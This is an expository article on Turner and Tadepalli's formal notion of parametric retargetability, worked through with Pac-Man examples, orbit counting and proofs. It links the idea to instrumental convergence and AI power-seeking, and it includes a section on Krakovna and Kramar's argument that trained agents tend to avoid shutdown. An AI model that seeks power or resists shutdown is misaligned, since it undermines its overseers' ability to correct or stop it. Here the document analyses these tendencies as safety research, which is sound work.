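# Parametric retargetability: when changing a parameter redirects what a decision procedure chooses

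## Decision procedures, parameters and outcomes

A decision procedure is parametrically retargetable if changing one of its inputs can move its choices from one set of outcomes to another. The input usually describes a goal, for instance by scoring outcomes. The procedure can be anything that turns such an input into a choice, such as a planner that looks for the best option, an agent that settles for a good-enough one, or a training process that produces a game-playing program. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) defined this property in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* and proved that if a procedure is retargetable from a small set of outcomes to a larger one, most settings of the input lead it to choose from the larger set. They interpreted this as a tendency to seek power, since an agent generally has to stay alive and keep its options open to reach the larger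 set.

The work began with *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which proved that in environments with certain symmetries, optimal policies tend to seek power. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation, and it is optimal for a given goal if no other policy does better by that goal. Trained systems are rarely optimal, so the theorem did not cover most of them. In a later online post, Alexander Turner found the same tendency in satisficers, agents that pick at random among all the options above some threshold of value. The tendency arose because changing the utility function could turn the agent towards a different outcome, and it did not depend on optimality. Turner called this property "retargetability", in a sense close to an informal definition by Alex Flint. The 2022 paper, published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS,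 generalised the idea and supplied the proofs. Turner's doctoral dissertation (2022) covers both the theorem about optimal policies and its extension to other ways of deciding.

This work builds on an older claim, instrumental convergence, which holds that the same intermediate steps serve many different final goals. Turner and colleagues give the example of Atari games, where avoiding death helps both an agent that wants to finish the game and one that only wants to satisfy its curiosity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its standard form in 2012, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's wording makes two claims and infers the second from the first. The first is that certain things, including power, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably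 pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because Thorstad has other values that weigh against it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers* is about what procedures choose, so it bears on the second claim as well as the first. Even where convergence holds, it may predict less than one would expect. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) contains a proof that no convergent instrumental goal ranks all the options an agent might face, which leaves many particular choices unpredicted.

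Retargetability in the formal sense raises two questions: what it implies about power and about real agents, and whether it is what people mean by a retargetable search, a search process that keeps working when someone gives it a new target. The answers depend on the exact definitions, which use a few ideas from decision theory and reinforcement learning.

### Outcomes, lotteries and utilities

An outcome is whatever result we track, such as the state in which a game ends, a whole sequence of states, or the receipt of a physical item. If there are *d* possible outcomes, an outcome lottery is a probability distribution over them, represented by a list of *d* non-negative numbers that add up to 1.

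With three outcomes in the order ghost, cherry, apple, a choice that leads to the cherry with probability 0.3 and to the apple with probability 0.7 has the lottery (0, 0.3, 0.7). A choice that leads to the cherry for certain also has a lottery, (0, 1, 0).

A utility function **u** assigns a real number to each outcome. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities, each multiplied by its probability. If the ghost has utility 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, the lottery (0, 0.3, 0.7) has expected utility 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 0 = 1.5. (Nothing in the definition requires the numbers to be sensible. An agent with this utility function would like best of all to meet the ghost.)

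A reward function does a similar job step by step. In the simplest case it assigns a number to each state of the environment, and the agent's total, or return, is

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where s₀, s₁, s₂ are the successive states and γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at each of the first three steps and nothing afterwards gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

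In machine learning, "reward function" has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with this one. Developers use a reward function to train a system, and the rewards determine how training adjusts the system's internal parameters. The trained system does not necessarily try to maximise reward, and Turner and Tadepalli say they use the term loosely when they apply it to a trained agent's goal.

### Environments and policies

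The standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probabilities of the possible next states for each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. In a maze game, a state would include the positions of the player, the enemies and the remaining food, and the actions would be joystick moves.

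Most textbooks include the reward function in the MDP. Turner and colleagues use what they call a rewardless MDP, which omits it, so that they can hold the environment fixed and study how the best behaviour changes with the reward function.

In the simplest version, a policy assigns one action to each state. "Move away from the nearest ghost" is a policy. Starting from a given state, a policy produces a sequence of states, possibly with some randomness, so each policy has an outcome lottery. One way to compute this lottery is to record how much discounted time the policy spends in each state. Suppose an agent spends one step at a junction and then stays at the cherry forever, with γ = 0.5. The junction gets a weight of 1, and the cherry gets 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1. Multiplying both by 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, which gives a lottery of one half on each state. A policy's return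 is the sum of each state's reward times its unscaled weight, so comparing policies by return is equivalent to comparing their lotteries by expected utility. Results about lotteries therefore carry over to MDPs.

A terminal state is one that the agent cannot leave. The "game over" screen is the usual example, and MDPs often represent an agent's shutdown as a terminal state.

### Pac-Man with three endings

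In the arcade game Pac-Man, the player steers a character through a maze, eating pellets and avoiding ghosts that kill on contact. Turner and colleagues kept the game's dynamics but dropped its score. In the position they consider, the character dies immediately if it goes left, while the other directions lead to thousands of different long-run endings.

Turner and Tadepalli cut this down to three terminal states. If Pac-Man goes left he dies to the ghost. If he goes right he can end at a cherry or at an apple. The two option sets are

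A = {ghost} and B = {cherry, apple}.

The agent can bring about any of the three outcomes with certainty, so the available lotteries are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Reaching any outcome in B requires Pac-Man to survive the first move. The only connection with power so far is that Pac-Man must survive to have a choice between fruits.

Suppose the agent's utilities for the three outcomes are 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible assignments.

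| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome | How to get it from (10, 5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost | leave everything in place |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | swap ghost and cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | swap ghost and apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost | swap cherry and apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | move each value one place right, the last to the front |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | move each value one place left, the first to the end |

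The ghost is best in two of the six assignments and a fruit is best in four. Each outcome receives the 10 in exactly two assignments, so a fruit is best more often only because B contains two outcomes and A contains one.

### Permutations, involutions and orbits

A permutation φ relabels the outcomes. Applying it to a utility function **u** rearranges the values of **u** among the outcomes, and the result is written φ·**u**. Three outcomes have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 permutations, one for each line of the table, and *d* outcomes have *d*! permutations. Together they form the symmetric group on *d* elements, S_d.

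An involution is a permutation that restores the original order when applied twice. Swapping ghost and cherry is an involution, and so is leaving everything in place. Moving each value one place to the right, with the last value going to the front, is not an involution, because (10, 5, 0) becomes (0, 10, 5), then (5, 0, 10), and returns to (10, 5, 0) only after the third application.

Involutions are enough to explain the two-to-four split. Two utility functions put the ghost first, (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5). In either one, swapping ghost and cherry makes the cherry best, and swapping ghost and apple makes the apple best. Applying each swap to each function gives four different utility functions, which are exactly the four in the table that favour fruit.

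Permutations also act on lotteries. Applying the same permutation to a lottery and to the utilities leaves the expected utility unchanged, because it only relabels the outcomes. For example, swapping ghost and cherry turns the lottery (0, 0.3, 0.7) into (0.3, 0, 0.7) and the utilities (10, 5, 0) into (5, 10, 0). The expected utility is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 0 = 1.5 both before and after the swap.

The orbit of a parameter is the set of all the variants that permutations can produce from it. In symbols, the orbit of θ is

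S_d·θ = {φ·θ | φ ∈ S_d}.

The six utility functions in the table form one orbit, and starting from any of them gives the same orbit. The function (10, 5, 1) belongs to a different orbit, because shuffling its values cannot turn the 1 into a 0. Every utility function belongs to exactly one orbit. There are uncountably many utility functions over three outcomes, but each orbit contains at most six, so one can count within an orbit without first deciding how probable each utility function is.

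Ties make orbits smaller. The function (10, 0, 0) has only three distinct variants, one for each place the 10 can go, and (5, 5, 5) has only one. An orbit can also shrink because the set of allowed parameters, Θ, leaves some variants out. If a designer always gives the ghost a utility of 0, only (0, 10, 5) and (0, 5, 10) remain from the table, and both favour fruit. Turner and Tadepalli call the remaining variants the orbit inside Θ.

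### The notation p(X | θ)

A decision procedure takes a parameter θ and returns probabilities of choosing outcomes. The probability that it chooses an outcome in the set X when its parameter is θ is p(X | θ). In the Pac-Man example, p(A | θ) is the probability of ending at the ghost, and p(B | θ) is the probability of ending at either fruit. A parameter θ favours B over A if p(B | θ) > p(A | θ).

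For an agent that always takes the outcome with the highest utility, the parameter is the utility function and the probabilities are all 0 or 1. With utilities (10, 5, 0), p(A | **u**) = 1 and p(B | **u**) = 0. Swapping the utilities of ghost and cherry reverses these probabilities. An agent that picks one of the three endings uniformly at random, whatever its utility function, has p(A | θ) = 1/3 and p(B | θ) = 2/3 for every θ.

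The parameter can be a number instead of a utility function. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, the decision procedure takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and chooses the ghost if the number is 1 and the fruit otherwise. The permutations shuffle the six numbers rather than the outcomes, and the orbit of any number contains all six. One member of the orbit favours A (the ghost) and five favour B (the fruit).

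In the simplest version of the utility-maximising procedure, p(X | **u**) is 1 whenever X contains an outcome with the highest utility, even if other outcomes tie with it. With utilities (5, 5, 0), both A and B get a value of 1, so these values cannot be the probabilities of two exclusive events. If the procedure instead chooses at random among the tied outcomes, each set gets 1/2. Both versions fit the definitions, because p only has to give a real number for each option set and parameter, and the definitions depend only on which of two such numbers is larger.

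The notation also covers procedures too complicated to write out. For example, let θ be the reward function that developers use in a training process, and let p(X | θ) be the probability that the resulting policy ends in X, accounting for randomness in both training and the environment. Nobody can give a formula for this probability when the policy is a large neural network. It may still be possible to argue about how the probability shifts when θ is permuted, and the definition of retargetability requires only information about those shifts.

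## The definition of retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli define a simple and a general version of retargetability. Both start from two option sets A and B, a set Θ of allowed parameters, and a procedure for which one can compare p(A | θ) with p(B | θ) at each θ in Θ. The simple version requires one permutation that redirects the procedure from A to B, and the general version requires *n* of them.

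### One permutation for every parameter

A procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if

∃φ ∈ S_d : ∀θ ∈ Θ : p(A | θ) > p(B | θ) ⟹ p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ).

The definition requires a permutation φ that turns every allowed parameter favouring A into a parameter that favours B. It does not restrict what φ does to parameters that already favour B or favour neither set.

The Pac-Man agent that always takes the outcome with the highest utility satisfies this definition. It favours A only when the ghost has strictly the highest utility. Swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry makes the cherry best in every such case, so that one swap can serve as φ.

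The formula introduces the quantifier for φ before the one for θ, so one permutation has to work for every parameter that favours A. If the order were reversed, each such parameter would need only some permutation that redirects it, and this could differ between parameters. Trying to retarget the same agent in the opposite direction, from fruit to ghost, shows that this condition is much weaker.

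Let Θ contain only the six arrangements of 10, 5 and 0. A fruit is best in four of them, and each of the four has a swap that makes the ghost best. Swapping ghost and cherry turns (5, 10, 0) into (10, 5, 0), and swapping ghost and apple turns (0, 5, 10) into (10, 5, 0). The agent would therefore be retargetable in both directions under the weaker condition, but it is not under the actual definition. Swapping ghost and cherry turns (0, 5, 10) into (5, 0, 10), where the apple is still best. No other permutation works either, because a permutation always turns different utility functions into different ones, and it would have to turn the four functions in which a fruit is best into the only two in which the ghost is best.

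Prose versions of the definition can easily lose this order. Turner and Tadepalli write that for every θ under which the agent chooses the ghost, we can permute θ to get the opposite choice, which sounds like the weaker condition. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), uses a similar sentence, and its formal definition omits the words "for all θ". The formula in Turner and Tadepalli's paper is unambiguous, and the results about majorities of parameters need the stronger reading.

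The simple definition also assumes that Θ is closed under permutation, meaning that rearranging an allowed parameter always gives another allowed parameter. Turner and Tadepalli call this version "simple" because it sets aside the question of which parameters are plausible.

### Several permutations at once

The general definition allows a restricted Θ and measures how strongly a procedure leans towards B. Take any θ in Θ, look at its orbit inside Θ, and pick out the members of that orbit that favour A. A procedure is *n*-fold retargetable from A to B if, for each θ, one can choose permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions for every θᴬ among those members:

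1. p(A | φᵢ·θᴬ) < p(B | φᵢ·θᴬ) for every i.
2. φᵢ·θᴬ is in Θ for every i.
3. φᵢ·θᴬ ≠ φⱼ·θ′ whenever i ≠ j, where θ′ is any member of the same orbit that favours A.

Condition 1 requires each of the *n* permutations to redirect the choice. It is slightly looser than the simple definition in one respect, because the permutations may differ between orbits. Within an orbit, they must each work for every parameter that favours A.

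Here is a case where the difference matters. Imagine a Pac-Man agent that overlooks the cherry when the three utilities add up to 10 or more, and overlooks the apple when they add up to less. Rearranging the utilities does not change their sum, so the agent has the same blind spot throughout an orbit. In the orbit of (10, 5, 0) it compares only the ghost with the apple, and the only permutation that redirects every parameter favouring the ghost is the swap of ghost and apple. In the orbit of (5, 3, 0) the only one is the swap of ghost and cherry. No single permutation works in both orbits, so the agent is not simply retargetable, but it is 1-fold retargetable. (The converse always holds. A simply retargetable procedure is 1-fold retargetable, because a closed Θ guarantees condition 2, and with only one permutation there is no pair for condition 3 to compare.)

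Condition 2 requires the redirected parameter to be one that could occur. Suppose Θ contains only (10, 5, 0) and (5, 10, 0), the two utility functions a designer would use. Swapping ghost and cherry turns each into the other, so the agent that takes the best outcome is 1-fold retargetable on this Θ. Swapping ghost and apple in (10, 5, 0) would also redirect the agent, but the designer would never use the result, (0, 5, 10), so this swap does not count and the agent is not 2-fold retargetable on Θ.

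Condition 3 prevents double counting when different permutations produce the same result, even if they start from different parameters. Turner and Tadepalli give a made-up example with the utilities 1, 2 and 3. Listed in the order ghost, cherry, apple, their procedure favours the ghost at (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 1), and favours fruit at the other three arrangements. Swapping ghost and cherry redirects all three parameters that favour the ghost, and so does swapping ghost and apple, but the two swaps produce the same three results. For example, swapping ghost and cherry in (1, 3, 2) gives (3, 1, 2), and so does swapping ghost and apple in (2, 1, 3). Only three parameters favour fruit, as many as favour the ghost, so the procedure is 1-fold retargetable, not 2-fold.

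A single permutation never sends two different parameters to the same place, so condition 3 only has to rule out overlaps between different permutations. Together, the conditions give every parameter that favours A its own *n* parameters that favour B, so any orbit with A-favouring parameters has at least *n* times as many B-favouring ones. When we can count an orbit directly, the ratio of B-favouring to A-favouring parameters gives an upper limit on *n*.

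### A restricted parameter set in use

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, applied the general definition to a parameter set that does not automatically satisfy condition 2. They consider an agent that has learned some reward function during training, not necessarily the one its developers used. Their Θ contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

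This set is not closed under permutation. Shuffling the rewards of states the agent visited in training can make its behaviour there suboptimal, which puts the new reward function outside Θ. Shuffling the rewards of unvisited states has no such effect, so Krakovna and Kramar use only permutations that leave the training states unchanged.

They then put the agent in a new state, where it can shut down (set A) or do something else (set B). They assume that no reward is negative and that the agent cannot return to any state it saw in training. Each permutation swaps the shutdown state's reward with that of a recurrent state, meaning one that the agent could reach and then revisit indefinitely.

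Suppose shutting down is optimal. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once, but it could collect the recurrent state's reward repeatedly. If the discount rate is high enough for repeated visits to be worth more in total than a single visit, the shutdown reward must be larger than the recurrent state's reward. After the swap, the larger reward is at the state the agent can revisit, so avoiding shutdown becomes better, as condition 1 requires. Condition 2 holds because the agent never visited either state in training. Condition 3 holds because different swaps move the large reward to different recurrent states, so the resulting reward functions differ. The value of *n* is the number of recurrent states for which the discount rate is high enough.

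### Four procedures and their verdicts

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the definition with four procedures for the Pac-Man choice between A = {ghost} and B = {cherry, apple}. The last column below gives the largest *n* for which each procedure is *n*-fold retargetable from A to B.

| Procedure | Parameters that favour A | Retargetable? | Largest *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser: takes the outcome with the highest utility | utility functions with the ghost strictly first | yes | 2 |
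| Number reader: takes A if the parameter is 1, B if it is 2 to 6 | the number 1 | yes | 5 |
| Random chooser: picks one of the three outcomes with equal probability | none | yes, vacuously | no limit |
| Stubborn procedure: always takes A | all | no | none |

For the maximiser, let Θ be the set of all utility functions over the three outcomes. Let φ₁ swap ghost and cherry, and let φ₂ swap ghost and apple. Both redirect the choice whenever the ghost is strictly first. Every rearrangement of a utility function is another utility function, so condition 2 holds. A result of φ₁ never equals a result of φ₂, because no utility function puts both the cherry and the apple strictly first. So the maximiser is 2-fold retargetable. It is not 3-fold retargetable, because two utility functions in the orbit of (10, 5, 0) put the ghost first, and a 3-fold procedure would need six others that put a fruit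 first, but the orbit has only four.

The argument still holds when the lower values are tied, because the two swaps turn (10, 0, 0) into (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10), which are distinct. By the same argument, a maximiser is *k*-fold retargetable when A contains one outcome and B contains *k*.

For the number reader, *n* depends on how the parameter values divide between A and B, not on the number of fruits. The only parameter to redirect is the number 1. Swapping it with each of the numbers from 2 to 6 gives five different allowed values that all favour B, so *n* is 5. It cannot be higher, because only five numbers favour B. If we removed the apple from the game, the number reader would still be 5-fold retargetable, while the maximiser's *n* would drop from 2 to 1. If 1 and 2 both led to the ghost, the number reader's *n* would be 2, and if 1 to 4 did, the procedure would not be retargetable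 from A to B.

The random chooser is always twice as likely to pick a fruit as the ghost, so no parameter makes it favour A. The definition only says what must happen if a parameter favours A, so the random chooser satisfies it vacuously. Turner's dissertation makes this point in an imaginary dialogue, in which one speaker says that we never have to redirect this agent away from A to begin with.

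The general definition has the same feature, and with an odder result. All three conditions apply only to parameters that favour A. When there are none, any list of permutations satisfies them, of any length and even with repetitions, so the random chooser is *n*-fold retargetable for every *n*. A procedure that always takes the cherry passes for the same reason. In these cases a large *n* does not mean that changing the parameter changes the choice. (Whether "retargetable" is a good name for such procedures is a separate matter.)

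The stubborn procedure also ignores its parameter, but it always takes the ghost, so p(A | θ) = 1 and p(B | θ) = 0 for every θ. Every parameter, permuted or not, favours A, so no permutation can satisfy the definition. Whether a procedure that ignores its parameter meets the definition therefore depends on which set it favours by default.

### Parameters that no permutation can change

A permutation can redirect a choice only by changing the parameter. Constant functions, such as (5, 5, 5) or the all-zero reward function, are fixed points of every permutation, meaning that no permutation changes them.

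A procedure that favours A under the all-zero function, **0**, is not retargetable from A to B on any parameter set that contains **0**, as Turner and Tadepalli point out. The definition requires a permutation φ such that the procedure favours B under φ·**0**. But φ·**0** is **0** for every φ, and the procedure cannot favour both A and B under the same parameter. This holds even if every other parameter can be redirected.

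In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple room by room, an agent trained without any reward signal tends to stay in the first room. Turner and Tadepalli attribute this to inductive bias, the tendency of a learning algorithm to produce some behaviours over others before the reward has any influence. If A is the set of outcomes in the first room, the all-zero reward function favours A and spoils retargetability. They exclude it from that part of their analysis by considering only reward functions that give each item in the game its own positive value.

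A fixed point doesn't prevent retargetability if the procedure favours B there, or favours neither set. Turner and Tadepalli check this for a learner that chooses among five slot-machine arms, one in A and four in B. If all five arms give the same reward, they argue from symmetry that the learner is equally likely to settle on any of them, so A has a probability of 1/5 and B has a probability of 4/5. The learner therefore favours B when the reward function is constant, and it is 4-fold retargetable.

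The argument depends on how the learner breaks ties. If it always chose the arm in A when its estimates were equal, every constant function would favour A, and the learner would no longer be retargetable on the full parameter set. Likewise, a Pac-Man maximiser that chooses the ghost whenever the ghost ties for the highest utility is not retargetable on the set of all utility functions, because (5, 5, 5) favours the ghost. The agent is 2-fold retargetable again if we exclude every utility function that gives two outcomes the same value. Ties would almost never occur if we drew the three utilities at random from a continuous range, but they can still determine whether an agent is retargetable, because the definition makes no exception for rare cases.

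The shutdown result of Krakovna and Kramar needs a small repair for this reason. Their Θ includes reward functions that give 0 to the shutdown state and to every other state the agent can still reach. Under such a function, all actions are equally good, and none of their swaps changes the function. If the algorithm breaks ties in favour of shutting down, the function favours A and the swaps cannot redirect it. Their proof works if we exclude such functions or assume a different tie-breaking rule.

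### Retargetable with respect to what

Whether a procedure is retargetable depends on A, B, the parameters in Θ, and the permutations we may apply. Calling a procedure retargetable without specifying these leaves out most of the claim.

Changing the option sets can change whether a procedure is retargetable. The maximiser is retargetable from ghost to fruit but not from fruit to ghost. The stubborn procedure is not retargetable from ghost to fruit, but it is vacuously retargetable from fruit to ghost because it never favours fruit. If A = {ghost, cherry} and B = {apple}, the random chooser selects from A with probability 2/3 and from B with probability 1/3 at every parameter. It is then not retargetable from A to B because, like the stubborn procedure from ghost to fruit, it favours the first set at every parameter.

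Retargetability depends just as much on the parameter set Θ, even when the agent's decision rule stays the same. If Θ contains only (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5), the maximiser takes the ghost under every allowed parameter, so it is not retargetable. If Θ contains only utility functions that give the ghost 0 and both fruits positive utility, the same maximiser is vacuously retargetable, because no allowed parameter makes it favour the ghost.

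Which permutations we allow depends on what we take the parameter to be and which rearrangements of it make sense. Turner and Tadepalli allow all permutations of *d* items, but we could allow fewer. Suppose the number reader's dial only let us swap odd numbers with odd numbers and even numbers with even numbers. The number 1 could then become 3 or 5 but not 2, 4 or 6, and *n* would fall from 5 to 2.

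Turner and Tadepalli give an example from Montezuma's Revenge in which the direction of retargetability depends on whether rewards attach to actions or to outcomes. At the start of the game, the agent can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose it will die unless it goes down. If rewards attach to the first action, an agent that picks the action with the highest reward is 4-fold retargetable from {down} to the other four, by the same reasoning as for the ghost and the fruits. For most arrangements of the rewards, it chooses an action that kills it. If rewards attach to where the agent ends up, it can reach far more outcomes by surviving than by dying at once, so it is retargetable from death to survival, and most reward functions lead it to go down. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over final outcomes, but also less useful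 in practice.

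## What "most parameter settings" means

Turner and Tadepalli define "most" by counting within orbits. Most parameters favour B over A by a factor of *n* if, in every orbit, at least *n* times as many parameters favour B as favour A. They write this as p(B | θ) ≥ⁿ_most p(A | θ), which means that for every θ in Θ

|{θ′ in the orbit of θ inside Θ : p(B | θ′) > p(A | θ′)}| ≥ *n* × |{θ′ in the orbit of θ inside Θ : p(B | θ′) < p(A | θ′)}|,

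where the vertical bars give the number of members in a set. A procedure that meets this condition has an orbit-level tendency towards B.

Take the Pac-Man agent that picks the outcome with the highest utility and breaks ties at random. Four of its orbits have these counts:

| Orbit of | Favour fruit | Tie | Favour the ghost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 5, 0) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| (10, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
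| (10, 10, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| (5, 5, 5) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The factor of 2 holds in every row, as it must. A surplus in one orbit cannot make up for a shortfall in another, so the relation would fail for *n* = 2 if even one orbit had three parameters on each side.

Turner and colleagues introduced the relation with *n* = 1 and compared it to a vote. Each member of an orbit votes for the option it favours, and members that tie abstain. The relation holds if B never loses, so it also holds when every orbit is a draw. If the maze had one ghost and one cherry, the orbit of (10, 0) would contain one vote for each, and "most" parameters would favour the cherry while "most" also favoured the ghost. To rule out such draws, they add a condition under which the reverse relation fails, so that B wins outright in at least one orbit. In a more extreme case, an agent ignores its parameter and tosses a fair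 coin between A and B. Every parameter then ties, so both counts are 0 and the relation holds in both directions for every *n*.

### Why retargetability gives a factor of *n*

Turner and colleagues asked whether several redirecting permutations guarantee a larger majority than one does. Turner and Tadepalli proved that they do. If a procedure is *n*-fold retargetable from A to B, the parameters that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least a factor of *n*. The proof uses each of the definition's three conditions once: every permutation redirects the choice, every permuted parameter is allowed, and different permutations never give the same parameter.

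For any orbit inside Θ, let *a* be the number of members that favour A and *b* the number that favour B. Let φ₁, …, φₙ be the permutations that the definition gives for this orbit.

1. Apply one of them, φᵢ, to all *a* parameters that favour A. Each result is in the same orbit, because one rearrangement followed by another is still a rearrangement. By condition 2 it is an allowed parameter, and by condition 1 it favours B.
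2. These *a* results all differ from one another. Undoing φᵢ takes each result back to the parameter it came from, so two starting points cannot share a result. Each permutation therefore supplies exactly *a* parameters that favour B.
3. By condition 3, no result of φᵢ is also a result of φⱼ when *i* and *j* differ. The *n* lists do not overlap, and together they contain *n* × *a* different parameters.
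4. All of these are among the *b* parameters that favour B, so *b* ≥ *na*.

If nothing in the orbit favours A, the last line reduces to *b* ≥ 0. Since the orbit was arbitrary, the inequality holds in every orbit.

The same proof works on a larger orbit. If the maze also contains an orange and the four utilities are 10, 5, 2 and 0, there are 24 ways to assign them, and the ghost is best in six. Swapping the ghost's and cherry's utilities turns those six into six arrangements in which the cherry is best. Swapping ghost and apple gives six more with the apple best, and swapping ghost and orange gives six with the orange best. A fruit is therefore best in 18 arrangements, three times as many as the ghost.

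The converse of the theorem is false. Suppose a procedure favours the ghost at (10, 5, 0) and (0, 10, 5) and favours fruit at the other four arrangements of 10, 5 and 0, which is twice as many. Only the three swaps redirect both of the parameters that favour the ghost, and any two of those swaps have a result in common. For example, (5, 10, 0) comes from swapping ghost and cherry in (10, 5, 0) and also from swapping ghost and apple in (0, 10, 5). The procedure is therefore only 1-fold retargetable, so the theorem guarantees a factor of only 1, although the actual factor is 2.

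### When two permutations give the same parameter

Without condition 3, the proof breaks at step 3. Turner and Tadepalli's made-up procedure with the utilities 1, 2 and 3 shows how:

| Favours the ghost | After swapping ghost and cherry | After swapping ghost and apple |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 2) | (3, 1, 2) | (2, 3, 1) |
| (2, 1, 3) | (1, 2, 3) | (3, 1, 2) |
| (3, 2, 1) | (2, 3, 1) | (1, 2, 3) |

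Steps 1 and 2 work for each swap separately, but the second and third columns contain the same three parameters. The two columns together therefore give only three distinct parameters that favour fruit, and a factor of 2 would require six.

The utility maximiser avoids this overlap because a different fruit is strictly best after each swap. In the made-up procedure, every redirected parameter gives both fruits the same high score. Swapping ghost and cherry in (1, 3, 2) raises the apple's score from 0 to 2, although the apple's utility has not changed. Turner and Tadepalli prove a more general lemma for checking whether a procedure is retargetable, and one of its conditions rules out such side effects.

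### The fraction *n*/(*n* + 1), and how it treats ties

A factor is easy to turn into a fraction. If *b* ≥ *na*, then *a* is at most *b*/*n*, so *a* + *b* is at most *b*(*n* + 1)/*n*. Dividing *b* by *a* + *b* gives

*b*/(*a* + *b*) ≥ *n*/(*n* + 1).

The bound is one half for *n* = 1, two thirds for *n* = 2, five sixths for *n* = 5, and 500/501, or about 99.8 per cent, for *n* = 500. The procedure that reads a number from 1 to 6 attains the bound for *n* = 5 exactly.

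These are fractions of the parameters that strictly favour A or B. Turner and Tadepalli state their lemma for the whole orbit, counting ties as agreeing with B. If *t* parameters tie, the fraction with p(B | θ′) ≥ p(A | θ′) is (*b* + *t*)/(*a* + *b* + *t*). Adding *t* to the numerator and denominator can only bring the fraction closer to 1.

This matters for procedures that often tie. Consider a satisficer that picks at random among the outcomes with utility of at least 3, and take the orbit of (10, 5, 0). In four arrangements the ghost has utility 10 or 5, so the ghost and one fruit are both good enough and each gets a probability of one half. In the other two the ghost has utility 0 and the agent takes a fruit. Two parameters favour fruit, four tie, and none favours the ghost. By the lemma's way of counting, all six agree with B, but only a third of them strictly favour it. (Turner and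 Tadepalli compare four decision rules on this orbit, and their caption gives a strict majority of two thirds for all four. That is correct for the other three rules but not for the satisficer.)

The strict fraction of a whole orbit has no general lower limit above zero. For an agent that tosses a fair coin at every parameter, the lemma's fraction is 100 per cent and the strict fraction is zero. The bound applies to strict preference only in orbits without ties.

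### Narrow wins count as much as clear ones

The relation depends only on which option set is more probable at each parameter, not on how much more probable it is. A parameter that gives fruit probability 0.51 and the ghost 0.49 counts as much as one that gives the ghost probability 1 and fruit 0.

Suppose a Pac-Man agent goes to the ghost for certain whenever the ghost has the highest utility, and otherwise tosses a slightly biased coin that gives fruit a probability of 0.51. The same two swaps that work for the maximiser redirect this agent, and their results are distinct, so it is 2-fold retargetable. In the orbit of (10, 5, 0), four parameters favour fruit and two favour the ghost. Now average the probabilities over the six parameters:

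- ghost: (2 × 1 + 4 × 0.49)/6 = 0.66
- fruit: (2 × 0 + 4 × 0.51)/6 = 0.34

Most parameters favour fruit, yet an agent with a parameter picked uniformly at random from this orbit would be killed by the ghost about two times in three. However large *n* is, the average can still favour A if the parameters that favour B do so only slightly and those that favour A do so completely.

This cannot happen when the probabilities are always 0 or 1, as in the result about optimal policies, because every win then has the same margin. For procedures that involve randomness, "most parameters favour B" and "the procedure usually chooses B" are different claims.

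### From counts to probabilities

We can turn these counts into probabilities by adding a distribution over parameters that gives all members of an orbit the same probability. Permutations leave such a distribution unchanged because they only move parameters within their orbits. Different orbits may still have very different total probabilities. If an orbit has *k* members and total probability *w*, its parameters that favour B have a combined probability of *wb*/*k* and those that favour A have *wa*/*k*. The first is at least *n* times the second in every orbit, so the same holds for the sums over all orbits. For instance, if we draw the three utilities independently from the same continuous range, the ghost is best with probability 1/3 and a fruit with probability 2/3.

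Without that symmetry the counts say nothing about the probabilities. Suppose a designer uses (10, 5, 0) with probability 0.9 and each of its other five arrangements with probability 0.02. Four of the six parameters still favour fruit, but the maximiser goes to the ghost with probability 0.92. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they say that the word "most" gives each member of an orbit equal weight, although people may be likelier to specify some members than others. (Whether an even spread is a sensible assumption about real agents is a separate question.)

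The 2021 paper also applies the relation to beliefs about the reward function, so that each element of the orbit is a probability distribution. We still need symmetry. Suppose we believe the utilities are (10, 5, 0) with probability 0.7 and (5, 10, 0) with probability 0.3. Permuting the outcomes gives six beliefs. In two of them the ghost is more likely to be best, and in four a fruit is. The theorem is correct about the six beliefs taken together, but we hold only one of them, and under that one the ghost is best with probability 0.7.

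Even with a symmetric distribution, ties limit what we can conclude. *Natural Abstraction* (2023), an online post about whether very different agents will come to use the same concepts, uses Turner and Tadepalli's results and explains this limit. If B contains *k* relabelled copies of A, then under any symmetric distribution the event "B contains a best option and A does not" is at least *k* times as likely as "A contains a best option and B does not". This does not imply that B is *k* times as likely as A to contain a best option.

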